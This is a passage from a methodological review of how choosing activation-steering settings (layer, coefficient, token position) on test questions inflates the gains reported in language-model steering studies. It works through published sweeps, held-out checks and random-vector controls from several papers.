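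Dividing the questions three ways leaves fewer for each purpose. TruthfulQA was one of Cui and Chen's 18 tasks, and a 3:1:1 division of its 817 questions leaves about 163 for testing. If steering flips a fifth of the answers, the standard deviation of one measured gain is 3.5 points on 163 questions, against 1.6 points on all 817. Cui and Chen reduced this noise by repeating the whole procedure 15 times per task with different random seeds and averaging the gains. However, the repetitions draw on the same pool of questions, so a significance test that treats them as independent will somewhat overstate the significance of the gains.

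With this procedure, steering produced gains on all 15 tasks that measured bias, moral judgement or alignment. On the three tasks that tested knowledge and reasoning, it helped one of the three models on every task and made little or no consistent difference to the other two. So some gains remain when settings are chosen on held-out data, but these results are a reason to be more cautious about claims that steering improves a model's reasoning.

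Cui and Chen chose the layer and the strength on a validation set, but they compared three ways of constructing the vector by their test results and named the best one for each group of tasks. Quoting only the best one's gain would be test-set selection, though on a small scale because there were only three options. They had also dropped some ideas, such as averaging activations over all the tokens of a prompt, after unpromising early experiments. Most research involves informal choices like these, and readers can rarely tell which examples influenced them.

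Kirtane and Huang, like Hundia and colleagues, chose their settings on separate validation data, even for benchmarks that came without a validation set. So the lack of one is not a good reason to choose settings on the test set.

### Inherited settings

Many researchers avoid a sweep by taking a layer or a coefficient from an earlier paper. Testing only one configuration prevents them from selecting a setting that scored well by chance, but the earlier researchers may have selected one that way on the same questions.

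Suppose a second researcher copies the setting that scored best on the test questions in the invented study of arithmetic problems, layer 15 with coefficient 3. If she uses the same model, vector and 50 test questions, she will get the same 36 right answers and report the same 12-point gain. The true gain is 4 points, so her result is inflated by 8 points even though she ran no sweep, and a reader of her paper alone would see nothing wrong. If she tests the setting on new questions instead, her gain should average about 4 points.

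The inflation therefore carries over because the questions overlap. The formula above still applies, with f as the share of her test questions that the earlier researchers used to choose their settings. Since many groups test on the same public benchmarks, this share can be large even when the groups have never been in contact.

Li and colleagues took the directions, K and α from TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to three other benchmarks of factual knowledge. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 points on TriviaQA and 4.4 points on MMLU. All three benchmarks used multiple choice, and the gains are similar to the 3.1 points that the same kind of steering added on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The larger gain of 12 points on TruthfulQA was for answers that the model wrote itself. The results on the new benchmarks therefore give no sign that the original choice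 of settings inflated the result.

Herbster and colleagues similarly reused their chosen configurations on MASK, a public honesty benchmark that played no part in the sweep. Two of their methods raised the Llama model's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. These results are better evidence than the scores on their own test prompts, because they don't depend on which prompts the researchers used for the sweep. Earlier researchers had found that steering does little for honesty. Herbster and colleagues attributed much of the difference to better training data and to their search for the right layer. If the gains had appeared only on the prompts in the sweep, selection could also have explained them.

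Testing the settings on a new model with the same questions is a weaker test. Zhuang and colleagues applied their vectors to two other models with the same architecture and beat SEAL by 5.0 and 6.0 points, which is good evidence that the vectors work in related models. But they tested on the same 500 problems they had used in setting the threshold. Related models probably find many of the same problems hard, so some of the luck in the original choice could carry over.

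When researchers copy scores from earlier papers, their comparison also depends on how the earlier researchers searched for settings and which data they used. Feng and colleagues copied the Llama 2 results of competing methods for three benchmarks of everyday reasoning and reading. If one group chose its settings on the test set and the other on separate data, the comparison favours the group that used the test set, even if both methods are equally good.

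A paper can follow an earlier method without adopting all its choices. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, built their vectors as Panickssery and colleagues did and scored the steering effect on held-out test questions. They used newer Llama and Qwen models, in which layer 13 of Llama 2 has no exact counterpart. Because the procedure for building a vector is general, reusing it does not carry over any inflation in the results from the earlier choice of layer.

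Li and Kasneci kept only the three most steerable behaviours, since Tan and colleagues had shown that many behaviours hardly respond to steering. They needed vectors with a clear effect because they were testing whether they could remove the damage that steering does to a model's safety training while preserving the intended effect of steering. The average across these three behaviours is therefore not a good estimate of how well steering works on a typical behaviour.

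## What published sweeps show about layer, strength and position

How much a researcher can gain by choosing settings on the test questions depends on how scores vary across the grid. Many papers print their sweeps, so readers can often estimate this gain. If the scores form a smooth, broad peak, the best setting is barely better than its neighbours, and reporting it adds little to the result. If neighbouring settings score very differently, or the best setting differs between two similar tasks, chance probably played a large part in the choice.

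The shape of the sweep's results matters only if the researcher ran the sweep on the test questions. Error bars help a reader judge the shape, but like an ordinary significance test, they don't correct for the researcher choosing the point with the highest score.

### Estimating the noise from the curve itself

A reader can estimate the noise even from a curve without error bars. If several neighbouring settings are equally good, the jumps between their scores are noise. Under the earlier assumption that every pair of settings has noise with the same correlation ρ, the difference between two equally good settings has a standard deviation of

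s = σ × √(2(1−ρ))

The expected overstatement, m × σ × √(1−ρ), is therefore m × s/√2, so the reader doesn't need to know σ or ρ. For example, if the scores of ten settings on a plateau typically differ by 1 point from one setting to the next (s = 1, m = 1.54), the best score is about 1.54/1.41 = 1.1 points too high on average.

This is only a rough estimate. It is too low if distant settings share less noise than neighbouring ones do, and too high if neighbouring settings really differ.

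### Layer

The best layer for steering toward a behaviour is fairly stable within a model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two models on 40 multiple-choice datasets. They measured steerability, which they defined in three steps:

1. Steer with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.
2. At each coefficient, measure how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour, using the difference between the raw scores it gives the two answers.
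3. Fit a straight line through the seven results and take its slope.

The slope uses all seven coefficients, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one before comparing layers. Tan and colleagues swept every layer on validation questions, about 100 for most datasets, and found that the best layer hardly changed across datasets. They then used layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and layer 21 of a Qwen 1.5 model for the rest of their experiments.

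The best layers agreed even though steering worked very unevenly across individual questions. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on nearly half of the questions. If the differences between layers had been small, this variation would probably have made the best layers disagree.

The result also makes it unlikely that Panickssery and colleagues found layer 13 by luck when they chose it on their test questions. The two groups used the same Llama 2 model and some of the same datasets, but Tan and colleagues chose the layer on validation questions and covered many more behaviours.

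Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose a separate layer for each of seven behaviours in four models. He first steered at every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. He then tried eight non-zero coefficients at each of the nine layers around the best one, all on validation questions. The chosen layers were:

| Model | Number of layers | Chosen layers | Commonest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 13, for five behaviours |
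| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 13, for four behaviours |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 13, for six behaviours |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 18, for five behaviours |

In 25 of the 28 cases, the chosen layer was within one layer of the one chosen most often for that model. The validation sets had between 68 and 300 questions, and the choices would have varied much more if they had been pure noise. Raj computed 95% intervals for his curves of behaviour against coefficient by resampling the questions at random 10,000 times.

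So for these behaviours, when the layer is chosen on the test set, luck probably affects only the choice among a few neighbouring layers, whose scores are likely to share some of their noise. But a layer that works in one model can be a poor choice in another. Qwen2.5's best layers were about two thirds of the way up the network, while the other three models' best layers were between a third and just over half of the way up.

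Steering for better answers to mathematics problems gave much less stable results. Kirtane and Huang chose a layer and a coefficient for each language on two benchmarks of mathematical word problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. These are their choices in Llama 3.1 8B for the eight languages that had a steered setting on both:

| Language | MGSM: layer, coefficient | MSVAMP: layer, coefficient |
|---|---|---|
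| Bengali | 20, 1.0 | 5, 0.5 |
| Chinese | 30, 0.5 | 5, 0.5 |
| French | 5, 1.0 | 15, 0.5 |
| German | 5, 2.0 | 30, 1.0 |
| Russian | 30, 0.5 | 25, 0.5 |
| Spanish | 30, 1.0 | 5, 0.5 |
| Swahili | 5, 1.0 | 5, 0.5 |
| Thai | 5, 0.5 | 5, 2.0 |

Only Swahili and Thai kept the same layer, and no language kept both its layer and its coefficient. Closely related languages also had very different settings. Kirtane and Huang got nearly parallel steering vectors for Catalan and Galician from the same translated sentences, but on MGSM they chose layer 20 with a coefficient of 3 for Catalan and layer 5 with a coefficient of 1 for Galician.

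Many of these choices were probably due to noise, since such similar languages and tasks seem unlikely to need such different layers. Each language had 83 validation questions on MGSM. If steering flips a fifth of the answers, the standard deviation of one measured gain is 4.9 points, about as large as the average gain on the test questions.

The best layer varied much less across languages on a third benchmark, XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Kirtane and Huang chose layer 10 for 11 of the 14 languages and layer 5 for the other three. Some of this agreement could come from chance features of the questions, which were the same in every language. But MSVAMP also used the same questions in every language, and as many of them as XNLI, and its best layers still ranged from 5 to 30.

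### Strength

As the coefficient grows, the behaviour usually becomes stronger up to a point and then weakens as the text breaks down. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, such as talking like a pirate or being deceptive, at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers. Behaviour scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance scores fell throughout. The best coefficient therefore depends on how much coherence the researcher is willing to lose, and deciding this after seeing the test scores is another way of selecting on the test set.

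The best coefficient also depends on the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, so a coefficient copied from a study with a smaller training set may be too low.

Raj looked for the coefficient that changed behaviour most while keeping the loss on each of three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. He did this for 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions. The best permitted coefficient was zero in 32 cases with a limit of 1 percentage point, in one case with a limit of 3 points, and in none with a limit of 5. Part of this change reflects noise in the benchmarks. Raj required the lower end of a 95% interval to stay within the limit, and with about 1,500 questions per benchmark, a harmless coefficient could easily fail the 1-point test.

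*Plateaus in AUSteer.* Feng and colleagues varied both settings of their method, the strength and the number of values altered inside the model. They reported that accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points over these regions:

- On COPA, strengths from 20 to 50 with 64 to 100 altered values.
- On MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, strengths from 10 to 50 with 16 to 50 altered values.

Within such a region, the best setting can beat a typical one by at most 1.5 points. This is small next to the gains on COPA, which ranged from 6.4 to 20.2 points over three models for the better of the method's two versions. On MAWPS, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 6.8 points, so 1.5 points could be more than half of the smallest gain. Feng and colleagues marked out these regions after seeing the scores, which makes the regions look somewhat flatter than they are. They gave no error bars and didn't make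 clear whether they plotted the surfaces from scores on test questions.

The best settings varied much more between tasks and models. Feng and colleagues list three best settings for each of seven tasks, apparently one per model. Strength ranges from 8 to 100 and the number of altered values from 2 to 100. None of the three best settings for MAWPS lies in the flat region described above, so a flat region found in one model may not include the best setting for another.

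Even similar tasks had very different best settings. SVAMP and MAWPS are both sets of arithmetic word problems, but in one of the three lists the best setting is 100 altered values at strength 10 for SVAMP and 2 altered values at strength 50 for MAWPS. Changing a few values a lot may have much the same effect as changing many values a little, which would explain part of the difference. The rest could be noise, with several settings performing about equally well.

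A rough choice lost very little accuracy in their quick search on 100 validation examples. For Llama 2, the search gave an average accuracy of 61.0% over five tasks, compared with 61.3% for the full sweep and 56.0% without steering.

*A steep curve on MATH-500.* Zhuang and colleagues ran their coefficient sweep on the 500 test problems with the shorter limit of 1,024 tokens, and gave no error bars. Negative coefficients mean less self-checking. The table shows the results for the SEAL vector and for their own final vector:

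| Coefficient | SEAL vector | Final vector |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.426 | 0.504 |
| −50 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| −20 | 0.258 | 0.260 |
| −1 | 0.192 | not given |
| 0 (unsteered) | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.190 | not given |
| 20 | 0.126 | not given |
| 50 | 0.070 | not given |
| 70 | 0.038 | not given |

The coefficients of −1 and 1 push in opposite directions, yet both raised SEAL's accuracy by about a point. These gains are probably noise, and they give some idea of how large the noise is. The differences between the stronger negative coefficients are much larger. SEAL's accuracy is 7.8 points higher at −100 than at −50, which is nearly four standard deviations if the two settings disagree on a fifth of the problems. Choosing the coefficient on the test problems would therefore have inflated the gain very little.

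The final vector's lead over the other vector shrinks as the coefficient approaches zero, from 7.8 points at −100 to 1.8 at −50 and 0.2 at −20. A researcher comparing them at −50 could not have told the difference from noise.

The limit of 1,024 tokens also affects the curve. Without steering, accuracy was 0.182 at this limit but 0.608 at 4,096 tokens, so the model evidently ran out of tokens on many problems. Steering shortens its reasoning, which helps most when the limit is low. SEAL's gain was 24.4 points at 1,024 tokens and 12.6 at 4,096. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether −100 is also the best coefficient at 4,096 tokens, the limit used for the main results.

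### When the best setting is at the edge of the grid

In the MATH-500 sweep, accuracy was still rising at −100, the strongest negative coefficient in the table. The best coefficient may lie beyond −100, so the method might do better than the reported result. But the trend can't be extrapolated much further, because overly strong steering eventually ruins the text.

If scores climb steadily toward the edge of the grid, as they do here, the trend is probably real and the grid was too narrow, so an optimum at the edge is not in itself a sign of inflation. If the last point is high but the points before it show no trend, luck is a more likely explanation. Lucky high scores are also more likely at the strong end of a range of coefficients, where scores are noisier.

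On XNLI, Kirtane and Huang chose a coefficient of 3, the largest they tried, for all 14 languages. This suggests that a larger coefficient might have worked better.

On MGSM, the chosen layer was at one end of the grid in 9 of the 11 languages with a steered setting. It was layer 5, the lowest, in six languages and layer 30, the highest, in three. In the six languages with layer 5, steering raised test accuracy by 7.5 points on average, so layer 5 probably works well, and an even earlier layer might work better. In the three with layer 30, the average gain was 1.2 points, or one question in 84. Layer 30 is near the top of a 32-layer model, so steering there can influence few later layers. It may have scored highest on the validation questions partly because it did little harm and partly by chance.

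Some limits on a sweep's range are deliberate. Feng and colleagues altered at most 100 values because they wanted to show that a small intervention is enough. Their best setting reached this limit in 4 of 21 cases, so altering more values might have helped there.

If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, a researcher can extend the grid, but she should do so using validation questions. If she adds settings because the test scores were still rising, she is doing an adaptive search on the test set.

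### Injection positions

Researchers rarely print sweeps over injection positions. Kirtane and Huang are an exception. They compared four schemes on MGSM with Llama 3.1 8B, using 84 test questions per language. Averaged over 12 languages, accuracy was:

| Tokens steered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Worked examples | 64.8% |
| Single token after the worked examples | 63.2% |
| Question | 63.9% |
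| Whole prompt | 63.7% |

The best and worst schemes differ by only 1.6 points. If two schemes disagree on a fifth of the answers, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, so this ranking could easily be chance. The table of positions has no error bars, but when Kirtane and Huang repeated their main experiment with three random seeds, steered accuracy in a single language had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 3.8 points.

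The differences within a language are much larger. In German, steering the worked examples gave 75.0% and steering the whole prompt gave 64.3%, a difference of nine questions. Choosing each language's best scheme on the test questions could therefore add several points in some languages.

Kirtane and Huang wrote that they chose the scheme, layer and coefficient on validation questions. Yet in all 12 languages, the accuracy they reported as their main result equals the highest of the four schemes' test scores. All four schemes tied in two languages, two tied for first in six, and one led in the other four. If the choice were unrelated to the test scores, the chance of picking a top scheme in all ten languages that had no four-way tie would be (1/2)⁶ × (1/4)⁴, or about 1 in 16,000.

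Validation scores should partly predict test scores, so the real chance is higher. But even a 70% chance of success in each language would give only about a 3% chance in all ten. The simplest explanation is that they chose the layer and coefficient on validation questions and then the scheme on test questions, though the scores alone can't prove this.

If each language's scheme was chosen by its test score, the effect on the average is moderate. The reported average is 65.9%, a gain of 4.9 points, while the four schemes average 63.9%. The choice would therefore account for up to about 2 points of the gain, and less if some languages really do need different schemes. Kirtane and Huang also tested a single configuration for all languages, chosen by its average validation accuracy, which scored 63.0%, a gain of 2.0 points.

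The readout positions mattered more than the injection positions in this study. Vectors built from the average over all tokens gave 65.9%, while vectors built from the last token gave 59.9%, slightly below the unsteered model. Ye and colleagues found that the better readout rule depends on the text, so this result may not carry over to other tasks.

Token position is easy to overlook when counting configurations. Layer and coefficient are numbers, so a sweep over them fits in a two-way table or heat map. Papers usually describe the token positions as part of the method, and researchers often take them from earlier work or existing code. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, Raj steered from the start of the answer onward, and Zhuang and colleagues steered at the beginning of certain paragraphs. A reader can't tell from these descriptions whether the researchers tried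 other positions first.

Even Kirtane and Huang, who report searching over positions, list only the layer and the coefficient in their table of best settings. A reader counting from that table would find 6 × 4 = 24 configurations per language instead of 96. If all the settings were useless and their noise were independent, the best of 24 would appear to gain about 10 points on 83 validation questions, and the best of 96 about 12.

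## Experiments that measure the inflation

A researcher could measure inflation directly by running one grid on one model and choosing the configuration twice, once on the test questions and once on separate ones. Published studies rarely report both results, and the closest comparisons are all incomplete. The cleanest ones concern behaviours such as sycophancy and writing style. The evidence is weaker for mathematics and reasoning, where inflated gains would matter most for judging what a model can do.

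### The best of a grid against a held-out choice

Ye and colleagues compared source texts and readout positions by steering Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B toward 20 targets. Eleven targets were mentions of ordinary things, such as cats or coffee, and seven were moods or styles. The other two were refusing to answer and giving nonsensical answers. They built each vector from 16 prompts, then asked the steered model 70 to 100 general questions per target, such as how best to begin the day. They used a judge model to classify each answer as a success or failure.

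One study tried up to five ways of turning hidden states into a vector. For most of these, it searched over four layers to read from, four layers to steer at and a range of strengths. Its main results are the best scores over this grid, and it warns that they may overstate what a setting fixed in advance would achieve.

To check this, they split the questions at random into validation and test sets, five times over. Each time, they chose both layers and the strength on the validation questions, separately for each target, and scored that choice on the test questions. The check covered vectors from three sources:

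- The prompt source is the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour.
- The hybrid source is the last token of a longer prompt, which contains an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished answer. For coffee, one unfinished answer is "A quiet evening feels nicer with".
- The answer source is the average over all tokens of an answer that shows the behaviour.

The table gives the lead of the first two sources over the answer source, in percentage points of success. The "best over the grid" column contains the differences between the published best scores. Ye and colleagues reported the held-out leads directly.

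| Model and source | Lead, best over the grid | Lead, held-out choice | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt | 21.7 | 19.8 | 1.9 (9%) |
| Qwen, prompt | 31.3 | 28.7 | 2.6 (8%) |
| Gemma, prompt | 30.5 | 28.1 | 2.4 (8%) |
| Llama, hybrid | 27.0 | 25.3 | 1.7 (6%) |
| Qwen, hybrid | 44.7 | 41.4 | 3.3 (7%) |
| Gemma, hybrid | 34.4 | 32.0 | 2.4 (7%) |

All six leads shrink by about 2 to 3 points. The two rows for each model share the same targets and answer source, so the six results aren't independent.

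These drops don't measure the inflation of a gain over the unsteered model. Both sources in each row had their own search, so luck raised both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the effect:

drop in the lead = inflation of the better source − inflation of the answer source

If luck raised the answer source's score by 2 points, for example, a 2.4-point drop in the lead would mean that luck raised the better source's score by 4.4. The better source's score is probably inflated more, because the answer source succeeded 12% to 28% of the time and the prompt source 34% to 59%, and success rates near 50% are noisier than low ones. But Ye and colleagues published only the held-out leads, so readers can't calculate each source's inflation from their figures.

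Some of each drop may reflect a poorer choice of configuration rather than luck in the original score, because a researcher who chooses on part of the questions will sometimes choose worse than one who uses them all. Ye and colleagues clearly chose a separate configuration for each target in the check, but they are less explicit about the main results. If the main results used one configuration for all targets, the two columns differ in more than the selection rule.

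The drops are small compared with the worst case. On 100 questions, a success rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 5 points. If all 16 combinations of layers were equally good and their noise were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 9 points too high, even if only one strength were tried. Averaging over 20 targets wouldn't reduce this inflation if the researcher chose a configuration for each target, because luck would raise every target's score. The leads shrank by only 2 to 3 points partly because of the cancellation. Some settings were probably also much better than others, so luck had less influence on which one was chosen.

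A drop of this size doesn't undermine the main finding, since the held-out leads are all about 20 points or more, but it matters for smaller differences in the same experiment. In Qwen, vectors averaged over a prompt and its answer scored 52.7%, while vectors from the last token of the prompt scored 50.6%. The held-out check didn't include this pair, and selection alone could account for a 2-point difference.

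Ye and colleagues also proposed cleaning up the hybrid vectors by running the final question and unfinished answer without the instruction and examples, then subtracting the resulting hidden state. The cleaned vectors beat ordinary contrastive ones by 9 to 26 points. These scores are again the best from a grid, but even the smallest lead is nearly three times the largest drop in the table. Their results on 16 word-relation tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, are more doubtful if they chose settings separately for each task. The smallest task has only 26 word pairs, so the best of 16 equally good settings could score about 17 points too high.

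In two of the three models, the choice of judge affected the results more than the choice of selection rule did. When Ye and colleagues rescored the answers with a different judge model, the prompt source's lead fell from 30.5 to 19.4 points in Gemma and from 31.3 to 22.1 in Qwen. In Llama, it fell by only 0.9 points. Held-out selection doesn't protect against this kind of error, because the same judge scores the validation and test answers.

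### Freezing a setting and testing it again

Raj tested his chosen settings on questions that had no part in the choice. He chose a setting for each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction under each of three limits on lost accuracy, making 168 choices. Some had a coefficient of zero and many were repeats, which left 109 different settings. He fixed these before testing, so a bad test result could not lead him to choose again.

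The average gain was 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions. Gain is the change, in the intended direction, in the probability the model assigns to the answer showing the behaviour. Each setting's gain differed between the two sets of questions by 1.9 points on average. The settings ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

The average inflation was about 0.1 points, or 1% of the gain. This estimate is less precise than one from 109 independent settings would be, because many settings share a model and a behaviour, and all four models answered the same questions. If the settings amount to 28 independent results, one for each combination of model and behaviour, the standard error is about 0.45 points. An inflation of 1 point, or 8% of the gain, would then fit the data, so Raj's result doesn't clearly conflict with the 6% to 9% drops in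 Ye and colleagues' experiment.

There are good reasons to expect little inflation in this case:

- An average of probabilities is usually less noisy than a count of right and wrong answers, because a question on which the model is undecided counts as about half instead of 0 or 1.
- The best layers were nearly the same across behaviours, so luck could only decide between a few neighbouring ones.
- If a behaviour grows steadily with the coefficient, the strongest coefficient that the accuracy limit permits comes first whatever the noise.

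A study that counts right answers on 50 mathematics problems has none of these advantages.

The limits on lost accuracy held up less well. Raj repeated his accuracy test, which uses the lower end of a 95% interval, on new questions from the same three benchmarks of academic knowledge, science and everyday reasoning:

| Limit on lost accuracy | Settings with a non-zero coefficient | Still within the limit on new questions | Also a clear effect on behaviour |
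|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | not given | 43 |

Raj chose every setting in the table because it had passed the accuracy test once. At the 1-point limit, only 9 of the 24 passed again. This need not mean that inflation was severe, with many harmful settings having first passed by luck, because the test is so strict that harmless settings often fail it too. With 1,172 to 1,500 new questions per benchmark, a setting that does no harm overall but changes 2% of the answers on each benchmark would pass all three tests at the 1-point limit only about 40% of the time, which is close to the rate Raj found.

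The same applies at the 3-point limit, where a harmless setting that changes 10% of the answers would pass about 80% of the time, and 44 of Raj's 55 settings (80%) passed. Some of the 11 that failed may really have lowered the model's score by more than 3 points, but the pass rates alone don't show this. Raj notes that the low pass rate at the 1-point limit may reflect the cautious intervals rather than real damage.

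Passing such a test once is therefore weak evidence that a setting will pass again. Enforcing a 1-point limit requires many more questions, whatever the selection rule.

### A small search in place of a large one

A reader can also compare a full sweep with a smaller search for the same method. Feng and colleagues ran both for AUSteer in Llama 2. The average gain over five tasks was 5.33 points with the full sweep and 5.02 with a quick search on 100 examples. If the sweep used the test questions and the 100 examples were separate from them, the difference of 0.31 points, or 6% of the full sweep's gain, would estimate the inflation plus any loss from choosing on so few examples.

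Feng and colleagues call the 100 examples a validation set but don't say whether they are separate from the test questions. Overlap would affect the estimate only moderately, because most of the reported questions would still not have been used to choose the settings. If all 100 came from each task's test set, they would make up a third of the questions in the smallest task, 3% in the largest, and about 18% on average.

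The larger uncertainty is whether the full sweep used the test questions. If Feng and colleagues ran it on separate data too, neither search used the test questions, and the 0.31-point difference doesn't measure the effect of test-set selection. If they did use the test questions, the inflation was surprisingly small. With test sets of these sizes, the best of 100 useless settings would appear to gain about 4.5 points on average over the five tasks if the noise were independent, or 2.3 points with a correlation of 0.75. A difference of 0.31 would then mean that many settings work about equally well and get the same questions right, which fits the flat regions in the published sweeps.

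AUSteer led SADI, the strongest competing method in Llama 2, by 1.85 points when both had a full sweep and by 1.54 points when only AUSteer was restricted to the quick search. If the full sweeps used the test questions, AUSteer kept its lead in a comparison that favoured SADI. On two tests of free-form writing, the quick search was also close to the full one. It lowered a score for avoiding toxic text from 89.2 to 88.5 and left the other score unchanged.

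A comparison from robotics gives a similar figure. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models that control robots, using the difference between hidden states from successful and failed attempts at a task. They describe choosing settings on 15 attempts and testing on 30 others in new surroundings. They also propose a shortcut that picks a layer from the geometry of the hidden states and narrows the other settings before any are tried. The shortcut required trying less than a tenth of the grid and recovered 93% of what they call oracle performance.

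An oracle in this sense is usually the configuration that scores best in the full grid. If so, the missing 7% combines luck in the oracle's score with any real advantage of its setting. If the 7% is a share of the total success rate, it is also a larger share of the gain from steering. In one set of ten kitchen tasks, steering raised the average success rate from 43% to 80%. Seven per cent of 80% is 5.6 points, which is 15% of the 37-point gain.

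The robot results are also noisy. Miao and colleagues give 20 success rates for the two main versions of their method on these tasks, and all are multiples of 1/15. With 30 attempts per task, about half should be odd multiples of 1/30. The rates therefore probably come from 15 attempts each, so a single attempt changes a rate by nearly 7 percentage points.

### When the questions change as well

In a second experiment on MGSM, Kirtane and Huang built the vectors and chose the settings entirely on MathOctopus, another collection of mathematics problems. Accuracy on MGSM was 63.5% without steering, 67.9% with steering based on MGSM's own data, and 65.9% with steering based on MathOctopus, so the gain fell from 4.4 points to 2.4. Using MathOctopus ruled out test-set selection, but it also changed the data used to build the vectors, so selection may not explain the whole drop.

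The baseline differs from the 61.0% in their main table because these averages appear to cover only nine of the twelve languages. Averaging the main table's results without Basque, Catalan and Galician gives exactly 63.5% and 67.9%. The 4.4-point gain therefore seems to come from the main results, for which they apparently chose the injection positions by test score. That choice could account for up to about 2 points of the average gain over all twelve languages, so removing it might explain the whole fall.

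Other explanations are possible. The vectors came from different problems and may point in a slightly worse direction. The best layer and coefficient for MathOctopus may also differ from the best ones for MGSM, in which case choosing them on MathOctopus lowered accuracy on MGSM. The difference could also be due to chance. On 84 test questions in each of nine languages, 2 points is only about 1.2 standard deviations if the two settings disagree on a fifth of the answers.

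Separating these explanations would take two more runs, one with MGSM's vectors and MathOctopus's settings, and one with MathOctopus's vectors and MGSM's settings. Kirtane and Huang ran a similar test on a different model, Qwen2.5 7B. They kept the settings chosen for MGSM but replaced its vectors with ones built from XNLI, which isn't about mathematics. Accuracy was 77.0% with the XNLI vectors, 76.5% with MGSM's own and 73.6% without steering. So vectors from other data aren't necessarily worse, which makes the settings or the positions a more likely cause of the fall. This evidence is indirect, since other exchanges of vectors between tasks gave more variable results.

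Raj's experiments show how much a gain can shrink when only the kind of question changes. He built sycophancy vectors from questions on one subject, either politics or language-processing research, and tested them on held-out questions about both, using the same layer and coefficient. In the nine cases with a clear gain on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of it on the other subject. His frozen settings had kept 99% of their average gain on new questions of the same kind.

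Results on free-form answers differed even more from those on the multiple-choice questions Raj had used to choose the settings. A judge model rated each behaviour from 0 to 4. Steering worked in both directions for sycophancy, which had an average rating of 1.35 when he steered away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he steered toward it. For hallucination, the rating rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether he steered toward it or away from it.

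To measure inflation, a researcher needs new questions of the same kind as the old ones. If a gain shrinks on a new benchmark, the original gain wasn't necessarily inflated.

### Giving random vectors the same search

A search over random vectors can show how much of a gain would appear without a meaningful direction. If the researcher picks the best random setting on the test questions, its gain combines luck with the real effect of disturbing the model. If she instead picks it on validation questions and then scores it on the test questions, luck no longer raises the gain on average, leaving only the effect of the disturbance.

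Steering with a random vector can have a real effect, such as making a model write longer answers or stopping it from favouring option A. Some random vectors will help and others will harm, so a researcher who can discard the harmful ones should expect a small real gain.

Kirtane and Huang gave random vectors the same search as their constructed ones. For each language in MGSM, they drew three random vectors, rescaled them to the length of the language's own vector and chose settings by the usual procedure. They did the same with vectors from other languages. The average accuracies over twelve languages were:

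| Vector | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | – |
| Random | 62.4% | 1.4 points |
| Most distant language | 62.1% | 1.1 points |
| Closest language | 63.6% | 2.6 points |
| The language's own | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Random vectors produced 29% as much gain as the constructed ones. Most of this gain came from Swahili (5.6 points) and Japanese (4.4 points). In four languages the random vectors lowered accuracy, and in Thai they left it unchanged. The standard deviation of an average gain over these questions is up to 1.4 points, so the gain from random vectors could be just noise in the test questions. It could also be a small real effect of disturbing the model. If Kirtane and Huang also chose the positions for random vectors by test score, part of that gain is inflation.

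The comparison is useful whichever explanation is right. Both kinds of vector went through the same search, so the 3.4-point difference between them is a better estimate of what the language's own direction contributes than the full 4.9 points. The language's own vector beat the random average in ten of the twelve languages and tied in Spanish. It lost only in Japanese, where no constructed setting had helped on the validation questions, so the procedure used the unsteered model.

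Li and colleagues searched only over the strength of their random direction, which gained 0.7 points on TruthfulQA but hardly changed the model's output.

To avoid so weak a control, Raj matched the disturbance as well as the length. He compared each of his 109 frozen settings with 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

- Random vectors of the same length, with the same coefficient.
- Vectors with shuffled labels. He built these from the same pairs of answers as the real vector, but for each pair he tossed a coin to decide which answer to subtract from the other. He then rescaled the result to the same length.
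- Random vectors of matched disturbance. He adjusted the coefficient until the vector changed the next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real one did.

The average gains on the test questions were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 points, against 12.4 for the constructed vectors, so merely disturbing the model barely increased the behaviour on average. This shows that the direction matters. But the near-zero averages don't measure how much a search could gain by luck, because none of the vectors behind them had its own search for the best layer or coefficient, and Raj averaged over all 20 instead of keeping the best.

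For each setting, he also checked whether the constructed vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the 20 controls, which lies between the highest and second-highest of them. It did so in 105 of the 109 settings against random vectors of equal length, in 92 against random vectors of matched disturbance, and in 79 against shuffled vectors. In the other 30 settings, more than a quarter of the total, at least one of the 20 shuffled vectors did as well as the constructed vector, so a researcher who tried all 20 and reported the best could have matched it.

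The best shuffled vector probably scores well mainly because it points partly toward the behaviour, rather than because of luck with the test questions. A shuffled vector still consists of differences between pairs of answers, so it can point that way by chance, and it would then work on new questions too. Scoring the best shuffled vector on a second test set would separate the two effects, since only the gain due to luck with the original questions would disappear.

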